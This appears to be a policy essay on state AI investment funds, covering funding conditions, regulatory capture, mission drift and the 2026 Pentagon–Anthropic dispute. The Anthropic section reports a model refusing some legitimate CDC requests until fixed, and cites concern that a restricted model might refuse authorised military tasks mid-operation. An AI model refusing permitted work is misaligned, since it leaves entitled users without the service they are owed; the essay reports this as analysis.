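The terms of such a contract can change substantially after the crisis that justified it, as happened with Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The original terms gave the Treasury a 10% dividend. In 2012, when both companies were profitable again, the Treasury and the companies' regulator changed the terms so that almost all the profits went to the government. Congress never voted on the change. By the time Davidoff Solomon and Zaring wrote, the companies had paid $182.4 billion under the new terms. After years of litigation, a jury awarded shareholders about $612 million in 2023. Officials could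 also trade away a safety condition, as they traded away Intel's milestones.

The two scholars propose that, outside a crisis, the government should publish the contract for a deal, take its time, have a clear legal basis, and treat similar companies alike. An AI fund could follow all four limits, and because its investments last for years, it could seldom use an emergency as an excuse not to. But a fund that publishes standard terms under a statute and offers them to every developer gives up much of the speed and flexibility that made it attractive.

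### Constitutional limits on conditions

American courts also limit what a government can demand in return for a benefit, even one it was free to withhold. Under the doctrine of unconstitutional conditions, the government can't make people give up a constitutional right in exchange for public money.

Two Supreme Court cases show how far the US government can restrict speech as a condition of funding. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the court let the government forbid abortion counselling within the projects it was paying for. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), Congress had limited HIV/AIDS funding to groups with a policy opposing prostitution. The court struck down that condition because it controlled what the groups said outside the funded programme.

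Most safety conditions should survive this test. Requiring an evaluation before release restricts what a company does, and companies have no recognised constitutional right to release an untested model. A condition would be more vulnerable if it dictated the developer's statements about the risks of AI or its models' output on political subjects. Courts haven't settled how far free speech law protects a model's output.

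Property has separate protection. When a landowner needs a building permit, the government can demand land or money in return only if the demand is closely connected to the harm the building would do and roughly proportionate to it. The Supreme Court developed this test in *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987) and *Dolan v. City of Tigard* (1994). Courts have mostly limited it to land. If they extended it to export licences for AI models, the government could probably still require security testing, which bears directly on the danger of exporting the model. A demand for 5% of the company would be much harder to justify.

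The AIG rescue shows that a court may find a funding condition unlawful and still award no damages. In *Starr International v. United States* (2015), a federal judge held that the Federal Reserve had no legal authority to take AIG's shares in exchange for its loan. But he awarded no damages, because without the loan AIG would have gone bankrupt and its shareholders would have been no better off. An appeals court later threw out the claim because it belonged to AIG, not to the shareholder who sued. A developer desperate enough to accept a legally doubtful condition would probably also struggle to recover damages.

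### Letting the law find breaches and the fund respond

A government doesn't have to choose between a law and a fund. It can have the regulator decide whether a developer broke its duty, and the fund respond to the decision:

1. The law sets the safety duties and gives auditors or officials access to the developer.
2. They publish a finding that the developer has complied or hasn't.
3. The fund's mandate lists in advance what the fund will do about each kind of adverse finding.
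4. The fund does it within a fixed time, or explains to parliament why it hasn't.

The biggest improvement is in knowledge, because the auditors see material that a shareholder can't get. The fund no longer needs its own AI inspectors, whom it would struggle to hire. It also has less risk of trading on inside information, because it waits for a published finding. Tomei and colleagues warn that the usual measure of an investment's risk may leave out fines and legal liability. A bad audit report helps other investors too, by making these harder to overlook.

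The information still has gaps. Illinois auditors will check whether a developer followed the law and its own framework, not whether its models are safe. A developer with a weak framework could therefore pass its audit. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened, but the reports are confidential, so the fund won't see them. The break-in at Australia's Medicare portal probably wouldn't count as such an incident, because it caused no death, injury or billion-dollar loss. A fund that wanted to hear about events like that would still need a notice clause in its own contract.

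The design repairs part of RESOLVE. A minister can say that the fund is following a rule and an official finding rather than making a political judgement about one company. Retaliation also becomes harder to justify when the finding comes from the developer's own country. If Norway's fund responded to an Illinois court's finding that an American developer had broken its framework, Washington could less easily call this a foreign attack on an American company.

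Even so, selling a $34 billion holding would be risky for the fund, and the fund's owner could suspend the rule. Responding in stages would help. The fund could question the company when the Commission opens proceedings, vote against directors after an adverse decision, and sell only after the company has lost its appeal or decided not to bring one. The disadvantage is delay, since a breach in early 2028 might not appear in an Illinois audit until 2029, and an EU case that goes to court could take years longer. By then the developer may have replaced the model several times.

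PRICE improves only if the fund can add a real sanction. Exclusion adds almost nothing to the fine, but a funding condition adds more. In the earlier example, a developer that broke the terms of a $5 billion loan after one year lost $400 million in interest savings. Suppose audits raise the chance of detecting a breach to 80%, and both the regulator and the fund then act in 80% of cases.

| Sanction | Full cost to the developer | Expected cost |
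|---|---|---|
| Loss of the cheap loan | $0.4 billion | $0.26 billion |
| Maximum EU fine | $1.2 billion | $0.77 billion |
| Both | $1.6 billion | $1.02 billion |

Only the two together exceed the $1 billion that a delay would cost, and the thin margin disappears if either chance falls to 75%. The sum also assumes that the developer took the loan, so the design does nothing for REACH when a company can raise all the money it wants elsewhere.

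Federal law can also stop American states from using their money to penalise companies. Wisconsin refused to buy from companies that repeatedly broke federal labour law, relying on official findings much as a fund would under this design. In *Wisconsin Department of Industry v. Gould* (1986), the Supreme Court struck the policy down because the state was adding its own punishment to a federal scheme. In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), the court stopped Massachusetts from penalising companies that did business in Burma, because Congress had set its own sanctions. A California pension fund could probably respond to breaches of California's AI law. If Congress passes a federal AI law, the fund may need permission in that law before it can respond to federal findings.

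The design leaves AIM untouched, since the same government owns the fund and writes the law. It could also weaken enforcement where the regulator belongs to that government. An adverse finding against a large developer would oblige the fund to act against one of its most valuable holdings, so ministers would have a reason to hope the regulator makes no such finding.

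## Capture: when the regulator owns the company

A government that owns part of an AI developer loses money when its own regulator restricts that developer. Owning the shares could therefore falsify AIM, the premise that the fund's owner wants safety and goes on wanting it. When OpenAI's offer of a 5% stake became public, Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) pointed out that the stake would give the government a "vested interest" in whether to limit the release of an OpenAI model.

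This is one kind of capture, in which a state body that should restrain a company comes to serve the company's interest, or its own interest in the company's profits. Capture can happen through lobbying, share ownership, or the people who manage the shares.

### Lobbyists, shareholders and staff

The economist George Stigler, whose 1971 article made the idea of regulatory capture famous, was writing about companies that influence their regulators, which can happen without state ownership. *Corporate Political Connections and Favorable Environmental Regulatory Enforcement* used close elections to compare American companies with and without connections to politicians. The two groups emitted similar amounts of regulated pollution, and the Environmental Protection Agency investigated them about equally often, but the connected companies faced less enforcement and paid lower penalties.

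When the state owns shares in a company, the company doesn't need to lobby against strict rules, because ministers want the state's investments to do well and can see for themselves how a strict rule would affect the share price. *OpenAI proposes 5% stake for US government amid Washington pressure* (Avcioglu, 2026) reports that President Trump said in May 2026 that he should have asked for a larger stake in Intel. By July, Intel's shares had risen nearly 400% since the government took its stake. A president who is proud of that gain is unlikely to support a rule that would reverse it.

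The people who manage the shares have interests of their own. A fund manager may want a place in a developer's next funding round, or a later job at the company. The US Minerals Management Service both collected the government's oil and gas royalties and regulated safety on offshore rigs. In 2008 the Interior Department's inspector general reported that staff in the royalty programme had accepted gifts from oil companies. After the Deepwater Horizon spill in 2010, the department broke up the agency and made separate bodies responsible for revenue collection and safety.

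Staff can also leak information. *State Ownership and Corporate Compliance* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found Chinese coal mines owned by local governments often got advance notice of inspections and shut down temporarily to hide their violations. An AI developer with a friend at the state fund might similarly learn which of its models the regulator planned to test.

### What a safety rule costs the owner

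OpenAI was worth $852 billion in March 2026. A rule that cut its value by 10% would cost its shareholders $85.2 billion, and the state would bear its share of that. Suppose the rule would also prevent $100 billion of expected damage to the public, so that it is worth having. The government will adopt it if

*k* × *H* > *s* × *D*

where *H* is the damage prevented, *D* is the drop in the company's value, *s* is the fraction of the company the state owns, and *k* is how much weight ministers give to a dollar of prevented damage compared with a dollar off the state's shares.

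| State's stake | State's loss from the rule | Lowest *k* at which ministers adopt it |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | Anything above zero |
| 5% | $4.3 billion | 0.04 |
| 50% | $42.6 billion | 0.43 |

Ministers who counted the damage in full (*k* = 1) would adopt the rule whatever they owned. In practice *k* is probably well below 1, because ministers would see the share price fall the next morning, while the disaster might not have happened even without the rule. A government with a *k* of 0.25 would adopt the rule if it owned 5% of OpenAI, but not if it owned half.

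The incentive is stronger when voters receive the money directly. Senator Sanders's fund is meant to pay each American slightly more than $1,000 a year. If a safety rule cut the value of the fund's companies by 10%, the yearly payment would fall by about $100 a person, or $400 for a family of four. His bill would make this drop more gradual by basing payments on the fund's average value. With a five-year average, the first year's cut would be about $20 a person.

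Alaska shows how dependence on a fund can build up. Its oil fund has paid residents since 1982 and now also helps pay for the state budget, according to Schena. So both voters and officials have a reason to protect it. But Alaska's fund holds investments across the economy, so a new rule for oil companies barely affects the payments. Sanders's fund would depend on the companies that the government has to regulate.

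A state that owns shares also has a financial reason to want safety, because a disaster could ruin the company. Private shareholders already have that reason. A state stake would make the government care more about harm to the company, but not more about harm to everyone else.

### How regulators treat public property

No country has regulated a frontier AI developer while owning a large part of it, so the evidence has to come from other industries. Konisky and Teodoro (2016), in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, studied two American environmental laws that apply equally to public and private owners. Their Clean Air Act data covered 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals from 2000 to 2011. Governments owned 11% of the plants and 18% of the hospitals. Their Safe Drinking Water Act data covered 4,277 larger water utilities from 2010 to 2013, of which governments owned 89%.

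They controlled for factors such as plant size, past violations, and local poverty and unemployment. The table shows what difference public ownership made.

| Facilities | Outcome | Public compared with private | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power plants and hospitals | Breaking air pollution rules | 9% more often | Yes |
| | Serious or persistent violations | 20% more often | Yes |
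| | Any punishment after a violation | 1% less likely | No |
| | A fine after a violation | 20% less likely | Yes |
| Water utilities | Health violations | 14% more | Yes |
| | Failures to test or report | 29% more | Yes |
| | Formal enforcement after a violation | 3% less likely | No |

The evidence on violations is fairly strong, although the air pollution result was no longer significant when Konisky and Teodoro included every other kind of large facility. The evidence of lenient enforcement comes mostly from the fines. Konisky and Teodoro argue that the other two results are also some evidence of it, since their data cover nearly every facility of these kinds.

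They argue that a public manager needs political support to raise money for new equipment, whereas a private company can more easily pass the cost on to customers, and that a fine on a public hospital punishes the taxpayers whom the regulator is supposed to protect. Public bodies also have allies who can change the law. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost a series of disputes over its Tellico Dam and then got an exemption from Congress. None of these reasons has much to do with share prices.

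The first of these reasons hardly applies to OpenAI, which can raise billions from investors. The other two would apply if the public owned half of it. A $1 billion fine would take $500 million from the public fund, and an owner with a majority in Congress could exempt the company.

Research on a third law, the Clean Water Act, found the opposite. The Institute for Policy & Social Research's *How Does the Deterrence Effect of Regulatory Enforcement Differ* summarises work by the economists Dietrich Earnhart and Sarah Jacobson, who followed 728 private and 1,787 government-owned facilities in six states from 1997 to 2016. After an enforcement action, government-owned facilities committed fewer violations, while private ones showed no significant change. Municipal sewage plants broke pollution limits more often than private facilities, but regulators also took action against them more often.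 Other government-owned facilities had fewer violations and received less attention from regulators.

So public ownership doesn't always make a regulator timid, and public managers may respond well to one that acts. This is only partly reassuring for a government that wants to own AI companies, because they, unlike sewage plants, may earn profits that ministers want to spend.

### When the state owns only a part

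A partly state-owned company that sells to the public is a closer match for OpenAI. Lin and colleagues studied 6,211 popular Chinese mobile apps from 4,558 developers before and after China's Cybersecurity Law, which the legislature approved in draft in June 2016. A testing company had checked every version of each app for 120 types of security flaw. The average app had about 26. Lin and colleagues compared how this number changed for private developers and for those in which the state held shares. They counted flaws rather than penalties, so lenient enforcement couldn't distort the measure.

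Apps from developers with at least 50% state ownership improved the most, ending with about 1.7 fewer flaws than private developers' apps. The improvement came from companies close to the government, separated from it by no more than a few layers of subsidiaries. Apps from developers with a smaller state stake ended with 0.7 more flaws than private ones, though the difference wasn't statistically significant.

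Lin and colleagues think that any state stake gives a company some protection from regulators, which grows gradually with the stake, while state control jumps when the state gets a majority and can appoint the managers. A company with a small state stake may therefore be protected from regulators without being controlled by the state. They estimate that compliance is worst when the state owns around 42%, but the margin of error is so wide that the true figure could be almost anywhere.

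OpenAI's proposal looks like the bad case, since it would give the government 5% of the income and no reported votes. Sanders's proposed 50% stake would barely meet the study's threshold for state ownership. But Chinese executives at state-owned companies owe their careers to the party, which gives them a reason to comply that an American director wouldn't have. Where fixing flaws threatened an app's advertising income, state-owned developers did no better than private ones, and delaying a major AI model would threaten far more income.

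Several studies find that state owners improve a company's conduct. Hsu, Liang and Matos (2021) looked at listed companies in 44 countries between 2004 and 2017 and found state-owned ones more responsive to environmental issues. *State-owned Shareholders' Participation and Environmental, Social, and Governance Performance of Private Firms* found that private Chinese companies did better on environmental and social measures when state shareholders invested in them. According to *Are State-Owned Enterprises Good Citizens in Environmental Governance?*, sulphur dioxide emissions fell where state firms were more dominant, but only in some Chinese provinces.

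These results are compatible with lenient enforcement. A state that cares about pollution can tell its companies to cut it, and they may obey even if the regulator never fines anyone. The outcome then depends on what the owner wants. A state fund that wanted AI safety might get more of it by owning a developer, but if a later government preferred higher dividends, the regulator would be a weaker check than before.

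### Stakes as insurance

Companies might offer shares because they expect lenient treatment in return. *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may be looking for insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own struggle to make a profit. A government that owned shares in them would have a financial reason to protect them from all three.

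OpenAI's offer fits this reading quite well. SAN's *The government may become a part-owner of OpenAI* notes that the government asked for shares in the Intel deal, whereas OpenAI volunteered its own. The offer became public on 2 July 2026, while the White House was limiting the release of GPT-5.6. Sam Altman had also spent weeks urging Congress to fund AI testing instead of requiring approval for each model, according to The Next Web's *US officials have discussed taking government stakes in AI companies*. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the offer looked like a "political move" to gain favour with the administration.

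However, Altman first pitched the idea to Trump in early 2025, well before the government delayed GPT-5.6. In April 2026, OpenAI also proposed a public wealth fund that would give people who own no shares a stake in AI's growth. A company can want both to share its gains and to win political favor, so the timing doesn't establish OpenAI's motive.

The 5% stake was worth $42.6 billion in July, so as insurance it pays for itself only if it reduces the owners' expected losses by at least that much. If the danger is a rule that costs OpenAI 10% of its value, or $85.2 billion, the stake would have to make the rule 50 percentage points less likely, which is a lot to expect from a gift. If the danger is losing half the company, as under the Sanders bill, existing owners stand to lose $426 billion, and a 10-point reduction would be enough. Sanders had introduced his bill two weeks before the offer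 became public. On these figures, the offer makes more sense as protection against a much larger claim on the company than against ordinary safety rules.

Capture can make regulation stricter as well as weaker. Stigler argued that established companies may want regulation because it protects their share of the market. If the government owned 5% of OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, as Altman proposed, expensive safety rules might raise the value of the government's shares by keeping out smaller competitors. Some of those rules could be useful, but a rule designed to keep out competitors won't necessarily address the most dangerous models.

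### Nvidia's licences

The US government has already accepted income in return for relaxing a restriction on AI. In April 2025 it stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China without a licence. In August it agreed to grant licences in exchange for 15% of Nvidia's revenue from those sales. The deal brought in little money because Chinese customers ordered few of the chips. But the government used the idea again in its licensing rule of January 2026.

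A share of licensed revenue ties the government's income more closely to its decision to grant the licence than ordinary shares do. If a licence allows $10 billion of sales and half of that is profit, a government with a 5% shareholding has a $250 million share of the profit before tax. A 15% share of revenue would give it $1.5 billion, six times as much, and it would get nothing if it refused the licence.

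Taking 15% of the revenue from H20 sales to China did not make the chip any safer in Chinese hands. The deal's defenders said that the H20 was far from Nvidia's best chip and that China could get similar ones elsewhere, but if that was true, the government had little reason to block the sales. The same arrangement for AI models would let a developer pay for permission to release a model, and the Treasury would earn the most by approving the models that sold best.

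### The reply from taxes and oil

Supporters of public stakes reply that governments already depend on AI companies. Governments tax the companies' profits and take credit for the growth, so a few shares should make little difference.

This is largely right for a small stake. The US federal government taxes corporate profits at 21%, so it collects $2.1 billion from $10 billion of taxable profit. A 5% stake would give it a claim on about $0.4 billion of the after-tax profit, raising its total interest by about a fifth. A 50% stake would add almost $4 billion and nearly triple its total interest.

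If a safety rule moves customers from OpenAI to a more careful rival, the Treasury can tax the rival's profits instead, but a government with shares only in OpenAI loses money. The tax argument is also weaker while developers make losses, because a company without taxable profit pays little or no corporate tax even when its shares are worth hundreds of billions.

Norway's huge oil fund is a poor example of the conflict between owning companies and regulating them, because it invests abroad and across the whole market. Supporters also cite it because Norway has an ambitious climate policy. The country introduced a carbon tax in 1991, and nearly all the new cars sold there are electric. But Norway's real financial interest in oil lies in its taxes on production and its majority stake in Equinor, and its record there is less reassuring, since it still licenses oil and gas production in the Arctic.

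Electric cars reduce oil use in Norway, but they cost the state little oil income because Norway sells most of its oil abroad. Ending new oil licences would cost it a great deal. A government that owned AI companies might similarly set strict rules for chatbots in schools but few limits on training the next large model.

### Safeguards

The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, advises governments in its guidelines on state-owned enterprises to separate their roles as owner and regulator. For AI, this would mean that the body holding the shares couldn't appoint, fund or instruct the officials who test models. The United States doesn't currently separate these roles. Its Commerce Department negotiated the Intel stake and also runs export controls on AI chips.

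Separating the owner from the regulator helps with leaks and conflicts of interest among staff, but it may not be enough. In Konisky and Teodoro's study, local governments owned 87% of the public power plants and state and federal agencies enforced the law, yet publicly owned facilities still got fewer fines. Lin and colleagues suggest one reason is that junior officials may treat state ownership as a sign that a company has political protection. The separation is weaker still if a president can dismiss both the fund's commissioners and the regulator's head. A fixed term for the regulator, and a duty to publish its test results before ministers see them, would give it more protection.

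Non-voting shares stop a government from running the company, which reassures other investors. They don't reduce the risk of capture, because the state still loses money when the share price falls. A veto without income gives the state some control but no financial stake. The government's golden share in US Steel, for example, pays no dividend, so blocking a plant closure costs the Treasury nothing on that share. An AI safety authority with a veto over dangerous releases and no claim on profits would likewise have no financial reason to approve them, but OpenAI proposed nearly the opposite arrangement.

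Broad holdings reduce the state's incentive to favour a company it regulates, but don't remove it. Suppose the government sold its $42.6 billion stake in OpenAI and bought a fund that tracks the American stock market, of which a listed OpenAI made up 2%. A rule that cut only OpenAI's value by 10% would then cost the state $85 million instead of $4.3 billion. A rule that cut the value of all the big AI companies by 10% would cost it at least $1.7 billion, because eight of them make up more than 40% of the S&P 500, by the Congressional Research Service's count. Gains in other holdings might offset part of that loss, since the fund would also own the banks and hospitals that the rule protected.

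Regulators outside the federal government provide another check. The European Commission and the attorneys general who enforce AI laws in California and New York have no reason to be lenient with OpenAI just because the federal government holds a stake in it. But the stake gives the federal government a financial reason to override the state laws. Congress could guard against this by including a provision in the law creating the stake that keeps state AI laws in force.

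## Mission drift and political use of the fund

A state fund can stop serving its purpose even if no company has captured it. Ireland set up its National Pension Reserve Fund in 2001 to help pay for pensions from 2025 onwards. When the country's banks came close to collapse, the finance minister directed the fund to invest about €20.7 billion in two of them. In 2014 the government turned what was left into a fund that supports jobs and business in Ireland. The minister had good reasons and parliament passed the necessary laws, but the money was no longer for pensions.

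Mission drift occurs when a fund's decisions come to serve aims other than the one its owner gave it. It can happen without the beneficiary that capture requires, such as a company or a treasury that profits from the company's shares. The owner only has to have a more urgent use for the money.

A fund for AI safety could give up safety for returns, jobs or national advantage, for instance if ministers asked it to demand less safety work from a developer that was about to build a data centre in a poor region. Ministers could also sacrifice returns by using the fund's money to reward supporters and punish critics. Independence from ministers protects a fund against political use, but it may make the fund more likely to neglect safety, because an independent operator is usually accountable for little besides its returns.

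### Why the measurable goal wins

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained why people with several tasks neglect the ones that are hard to measure. Applied to a fund, a simple version of their multitask model works like this:

1. The operator divides its effort between returns and safety. An extra hour is equally tiring whichever goal it serves.
2. The owner can't see effort. It sees only a measure of each result, which mixes effort with luck.
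3. The owner pays a salary plus a bonus, at a rate *b*₁ for measured returns and *b*₂ for measured safety.
4. The operator spends every hour on the goal with the higher bonus. To get work on both, the owner has to set *b*₁ equal to *b*₂.
5. Bonuses make the operator's pay depend on luck, and it wants compensation for that risk.

In the model, the compensation is

½ × *r* × (*b*₁² × *σ*₁² + *b*₂² × *σ*₂²)

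where *r* is how much the operator dislikes risk, and *σ*₁² and *σ*₂² are the variances of luck in the two measures. If safety is almost impossible to measure, *σ*₂² is enormous and even a small bonus for safety costs too much. The owner therefore sets *b*₂ at zero. But then any bonus for returns draws all the effort away from safety. An owner that cares enough about safety should pay no bonus for returns either, and rely on the operator to do a decent job for a salary.

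Even without a cash bonus, fund managers have a reason to favor returns over safety, because their reputation and reappointment depend on returns. Returns can be measured every trading day, while the only evidence on safety may be one disaster in twenty years. The fund's owner could instead count managers' meetings with developers or score the developers' disclosures, but managers would then focus on holding meetings and collecting disclosures rather than on improving safety.

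Holmström and Milgrom suggest giving measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people. Norway did this by creating a separate ethics council, although the country's 2026 review would have the central bank both choose the sanctions and earn the returns.

A second goal also makes the operator harder to judge, since it can blame poor returns on safety and poor safety on the need for returns. Suppose luck alone moves a fund's return by 0.4 percentage points a year relative to the market, and a minister's favourite projects cost it 0.05 points a year. For a fund of $2.3 trillion, that is $1.15 billion a year. An auditor who looked only at total returns would need *n* years to be reasonably sure that the loss wasn't bad luck, where

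0.05 = 2 × 0.4/√*n*

This gives 256 years. Returns given up for safety would be just as hard to detect, so the owner can't tell from total returns whether the money went to safety or to politics. Senator Sanders's commission, with five unranked goals, would have even more ways to explain a bad result.

### Rules about other aims

Principle 19 of the Santiago Principles, a voluntary code for sovereign wealth funds, allows a fund to pursue goals such as AI safety or job creation if it discloses them in its investment policy. Under Principle 20, funds shouldn't use privileged information or improper government influence when competing with private investors, so a safety fund that followed the code couldn't trade on a regulator's unpublished test results.

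Many funds signed the code without following it. Behrendt (2010), in *Sovereign Wealth Funds*, compared the public documents of the 26 signatories with the code's 24 principles. The funds of Norway, New Zealand, Australia and Ireland met at least 80% of them, while a substantial group, including several large Gulf funds near the bottom, met less than half. Compliance correlated with the quality of government, and most closely with how democratic the country was. These scores are old, and some funds may have improved, but Rose (2019), in *The Political and Governance Risks of Sovereign Wealth*, still describes the code as soft law that relies on the funds to police themselves. Disclosure lets the public see drift, but a government can comply fully and still change its fund's aim, as Ireland did with its pension fund despite the high score.

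Pension trustees owe their members a stricter legal duty. In the British case *Cowan v Scargill* (1984), the mineworkers' union wanted its pension scheme to stop making new investments abroad and in industries that competed with coal. The court ruled against the union's trustees, holding that they normally had to seek the best financial return for members, even when the miners' own industry was in trouble.

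The same duty that best protects a fund against political use also makes it a weak tool for public safety. Trustees can press an AI developer to test its models because a disaster would damage the portfolio, but they can't give up much return simply to protect the public. Britain's Law Commission said in 2014 that trustees may act on a non-financial concern if they have good reason to think members share it and acting on it doesn't risk significant financial harm to the fund. A vote for more testing would easily meet this standard, but excluding a company that made up 3% of the market might not.

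### When politicians run the money

Aleksandar Andonov, Yael Hochberg and Joshua Rauh (2018) studied the private equity investments of about 200 American public pension funds in *Political Representation and Governance*. The more state officials a fund had on its board, the worse its investments did. Recent performance is unlikely to explain the choice of board members, because state laws, many of them decades old, often determine who sits on the board. The officials had relatively strong financial education and experience, so ignorance doesn't explain the poor results. Some of their choices looked politically convenient, and results were worse where the finance industry had given more in political contributions. Boards dominated by members whom workers and pensioners had elected also did worse, though by less, apparently because those members lacked financial experience.

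*The Investment Strategies of Sovereign Wealth Funds* (Shai Bernstein, Josh Lerner and Antoinette Schoar, 2013) examined 2,662 investments that 29 funds made between 1984 and 2007. It found that funds with politicians involved in their management were much more likely to invest at home than funds that used outside managers. The funds with politicians involved also tended to buy into industries whose shares were expensive relative to earnings, and those valuations then fell.

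The pension study is the stronger evidence. Governments may well put politicians in charge of a fund because they already want it to invest at home, in which case the policy explains the appointments. Rose warns that in most research on sovereign funds, a dataset may contain thousands of trades but only a few dozen funds, so one large fund can create an apparently political pattern. He thinks sovereign funds have generally been benign investors abroad and that the serious risks are at home.

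The extreme case of domestic misuse is 1MDB, a Malaysian state development company founded in 2009. Prime Minister Najib Razak, who was also the finance minister, chaired its advisory board, and its major investments required his written approval. The US Justice Department estimates that officials and their associates stole more than $4.5 billion from it between 2009 and 2015. Malaysian courts have since convicted Najib of abuse of power and money laundering.

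Theft on that scale goes far beyond drift, but the weak oversight that allowed it is relevant here. One man represented the owner, supervised the operator and approved the deals, so nobody in a position to object was independent of him. A bad purchase is also easier to hide when the asset has no market price. A fund that negotiated private stakes in AI developers would therefore need much closer oversight than one that buys listed shares, and someone other than its owner would have to provide it.

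### The same tool in opposite hands

American states have already used public money to push companies in opposite directions. A 2019 Illinois law required public funds to consider sustainability. In 2021, Texas told its funds to sell their shares in financial firms that it judged to be boycotting energy companies. The Texas Permanent School Fund withdrew $8.5 billion from the asset manager BlackRock in 2024.

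BlackRock left an alliance of asset managers committed to net zero emissions in January 2025, and Texas removed it from the blacklist that June. Texas's campaign may have contributed to BlackRock's departure, though the company was under pressure from many sides. The case is an awkward precedent for anyone who wants state capital to make companies keep their commitments, because Texas rewarded a company for giving one up.

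After Texas passed laws targeting banks over their policies on fossil fuels and guns, several big banks stopped arranging bonds for towns and other public borrowers in the state. *Gas, Guns, and Governments*, by Daniel Garrett and Ivan Ivanov, estimates that these borrowers would pay an extra $303 million to $532 million in interest on $32 billion of debt. In Oklahoma, a retired public employee sued over the state's version of the energy law. A state judge blocked it in 2024, partly because it conflicted with the trustees' duty under the state constitution to reserve pension money for members.

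Different states can give their funds conflicting instructions, and a national fund would face the same problem when governments change. One government could tell it to favour developers that delay risky models, and the next could tell it to favour those that don't.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the US government used its spending power against a developer's safety limits. The facts come mainly from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. In July 2025 the Pentagon had agreed to pay Anthropic up to $200 million over two years. Anthropic's terms barred the military from using its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these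 two, because it thought Claude wasn't reliable enough for such work and feared that existing law didn't cover the surveillance AI makes possible.

On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, a designation that lets the Pentagon shut a supplier out of sensitive systems. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. The formal label followed in early March under two laws, so two courts had to rule on it.

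In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim on 27 August. She found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism and denied it a fair process, and that the label didn't fit the law. The government's only justification for its three actions was a four-page memo written after two of them. The official who wrote it warned that Anthropic could disable Claude in the middle of an operation, but the government later backed away from that claim, since the company has no access to the model once the military has it. The day after the formal decision, the same official was still negotiating and told Amodei by email that "we are very close here". Lin blocked Trump's ban across the government and Hegseth's ban on contractors, but made clear that the Pentagon may choose whichever AI supplier it likes.

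The appeals court in Washington had refused in April to suspend the label under the other law. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed the financial harm to one company against interfering with military procurement during a war. On 25 September it upheld the label by two votes to one. Huamani's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but thought they made no difference. Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, so the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the model would refuse tasks the department considered authorised.

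Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she read the law as aimed at covert sabotage by bad actors. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) warns other suppliers that openly agreed limits on how a customer uses a product may now count as a security risk. CCIA is a technology trade association and filed a brief for Anthropic. The ruling covers only work for the Defense Department, but it lets the Pentagon stop its contractors from using Claude in that work. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree.

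The government's case has some force. An army can't plan around software that may refuse a lawful order. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the court's majority found the prospect of a model shutting down during an operation "deeply sobering". Hegseth also argued that the president and the American people should decide how the military fights, rather than "unelected tech executives". People who want public ownership of AI companies reason in much the same way, but the public's representatives may decide to remove a safety limit.

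### What carries over to a fund

As a buyer of software, the Pentagon has a direct interest in what Claude will do, and courts give it a lot of room on national security. A fund that sells shares has neither advantage. The sanction was also much heavier than a share sale. The contract was worth at most $100 million a year, but Anthropic says the label cost it billions in lost business, because other companies had reason to avoid Anthropic too. The company still did not give up its two limits, and in November it sold $93.5 billion of shares to the public.

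In January, Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services must allow any lawful use. A fund could put the same term into a loan, a share purchase or a guarantee for a data centre, and a developer that needed the money more than Anthropic did might sign. A government that held most of a developer's votes wouldn't need a contract, because it could elect directors who would remove the developer's limits on use.

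The courts would probably protect a developer less against a fund. Anthropic won in San Francisco because officials had announced their anger on social media and imposed penalties far beyond cancelling a contract. If a fund quietly declined to invest in a developer that kept such limits, the developer would struggle to prove it was being punished. The refusal would look much more like choosing a supplier, which Lin's ruling leaves the government free to do.

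A developer also cannot assume that a government has one settled view of safety. Four days after winning in the appeals court, the Trump administration signed the White House accord on safety controls, which Anthropic also signed.

### Safeguards and what they cost

A narrow criterion is the best protection against drift, because a fund with one clear task has fewer excuses to pursue others. The law could limit the fund to seeking returns and acting on official findings that a developer has broken its safety framework. This also eases the measurement problem, since anyone can check whether there was a finding and whether the fund responded. The drawback is that the fund must ignore dangers outside the criterion, including any that a weak framework leaves out.

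The law could also bar the fund from requiring a developer to loosen a published safety limit. That would have ruled out an "all lawful uses" clause, but it would also protect limits that are mistakes. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic helped fix the problem. A fund under this rule couldn't have made that fix a condition of investing.

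If advice were independent, the person who wants something from a developer would not also judge it. Pentagon rules call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence before the department labels a supplier a risk. But the memo against Anthropic came from Emil Michael, the under secretary for research, who had been negotiating the contract. The government later conceded procedural errors. However, independent advisers take longer, and voters can't remove them. A government that can't influence the advice may also suspend the procedure, as Norway's did.

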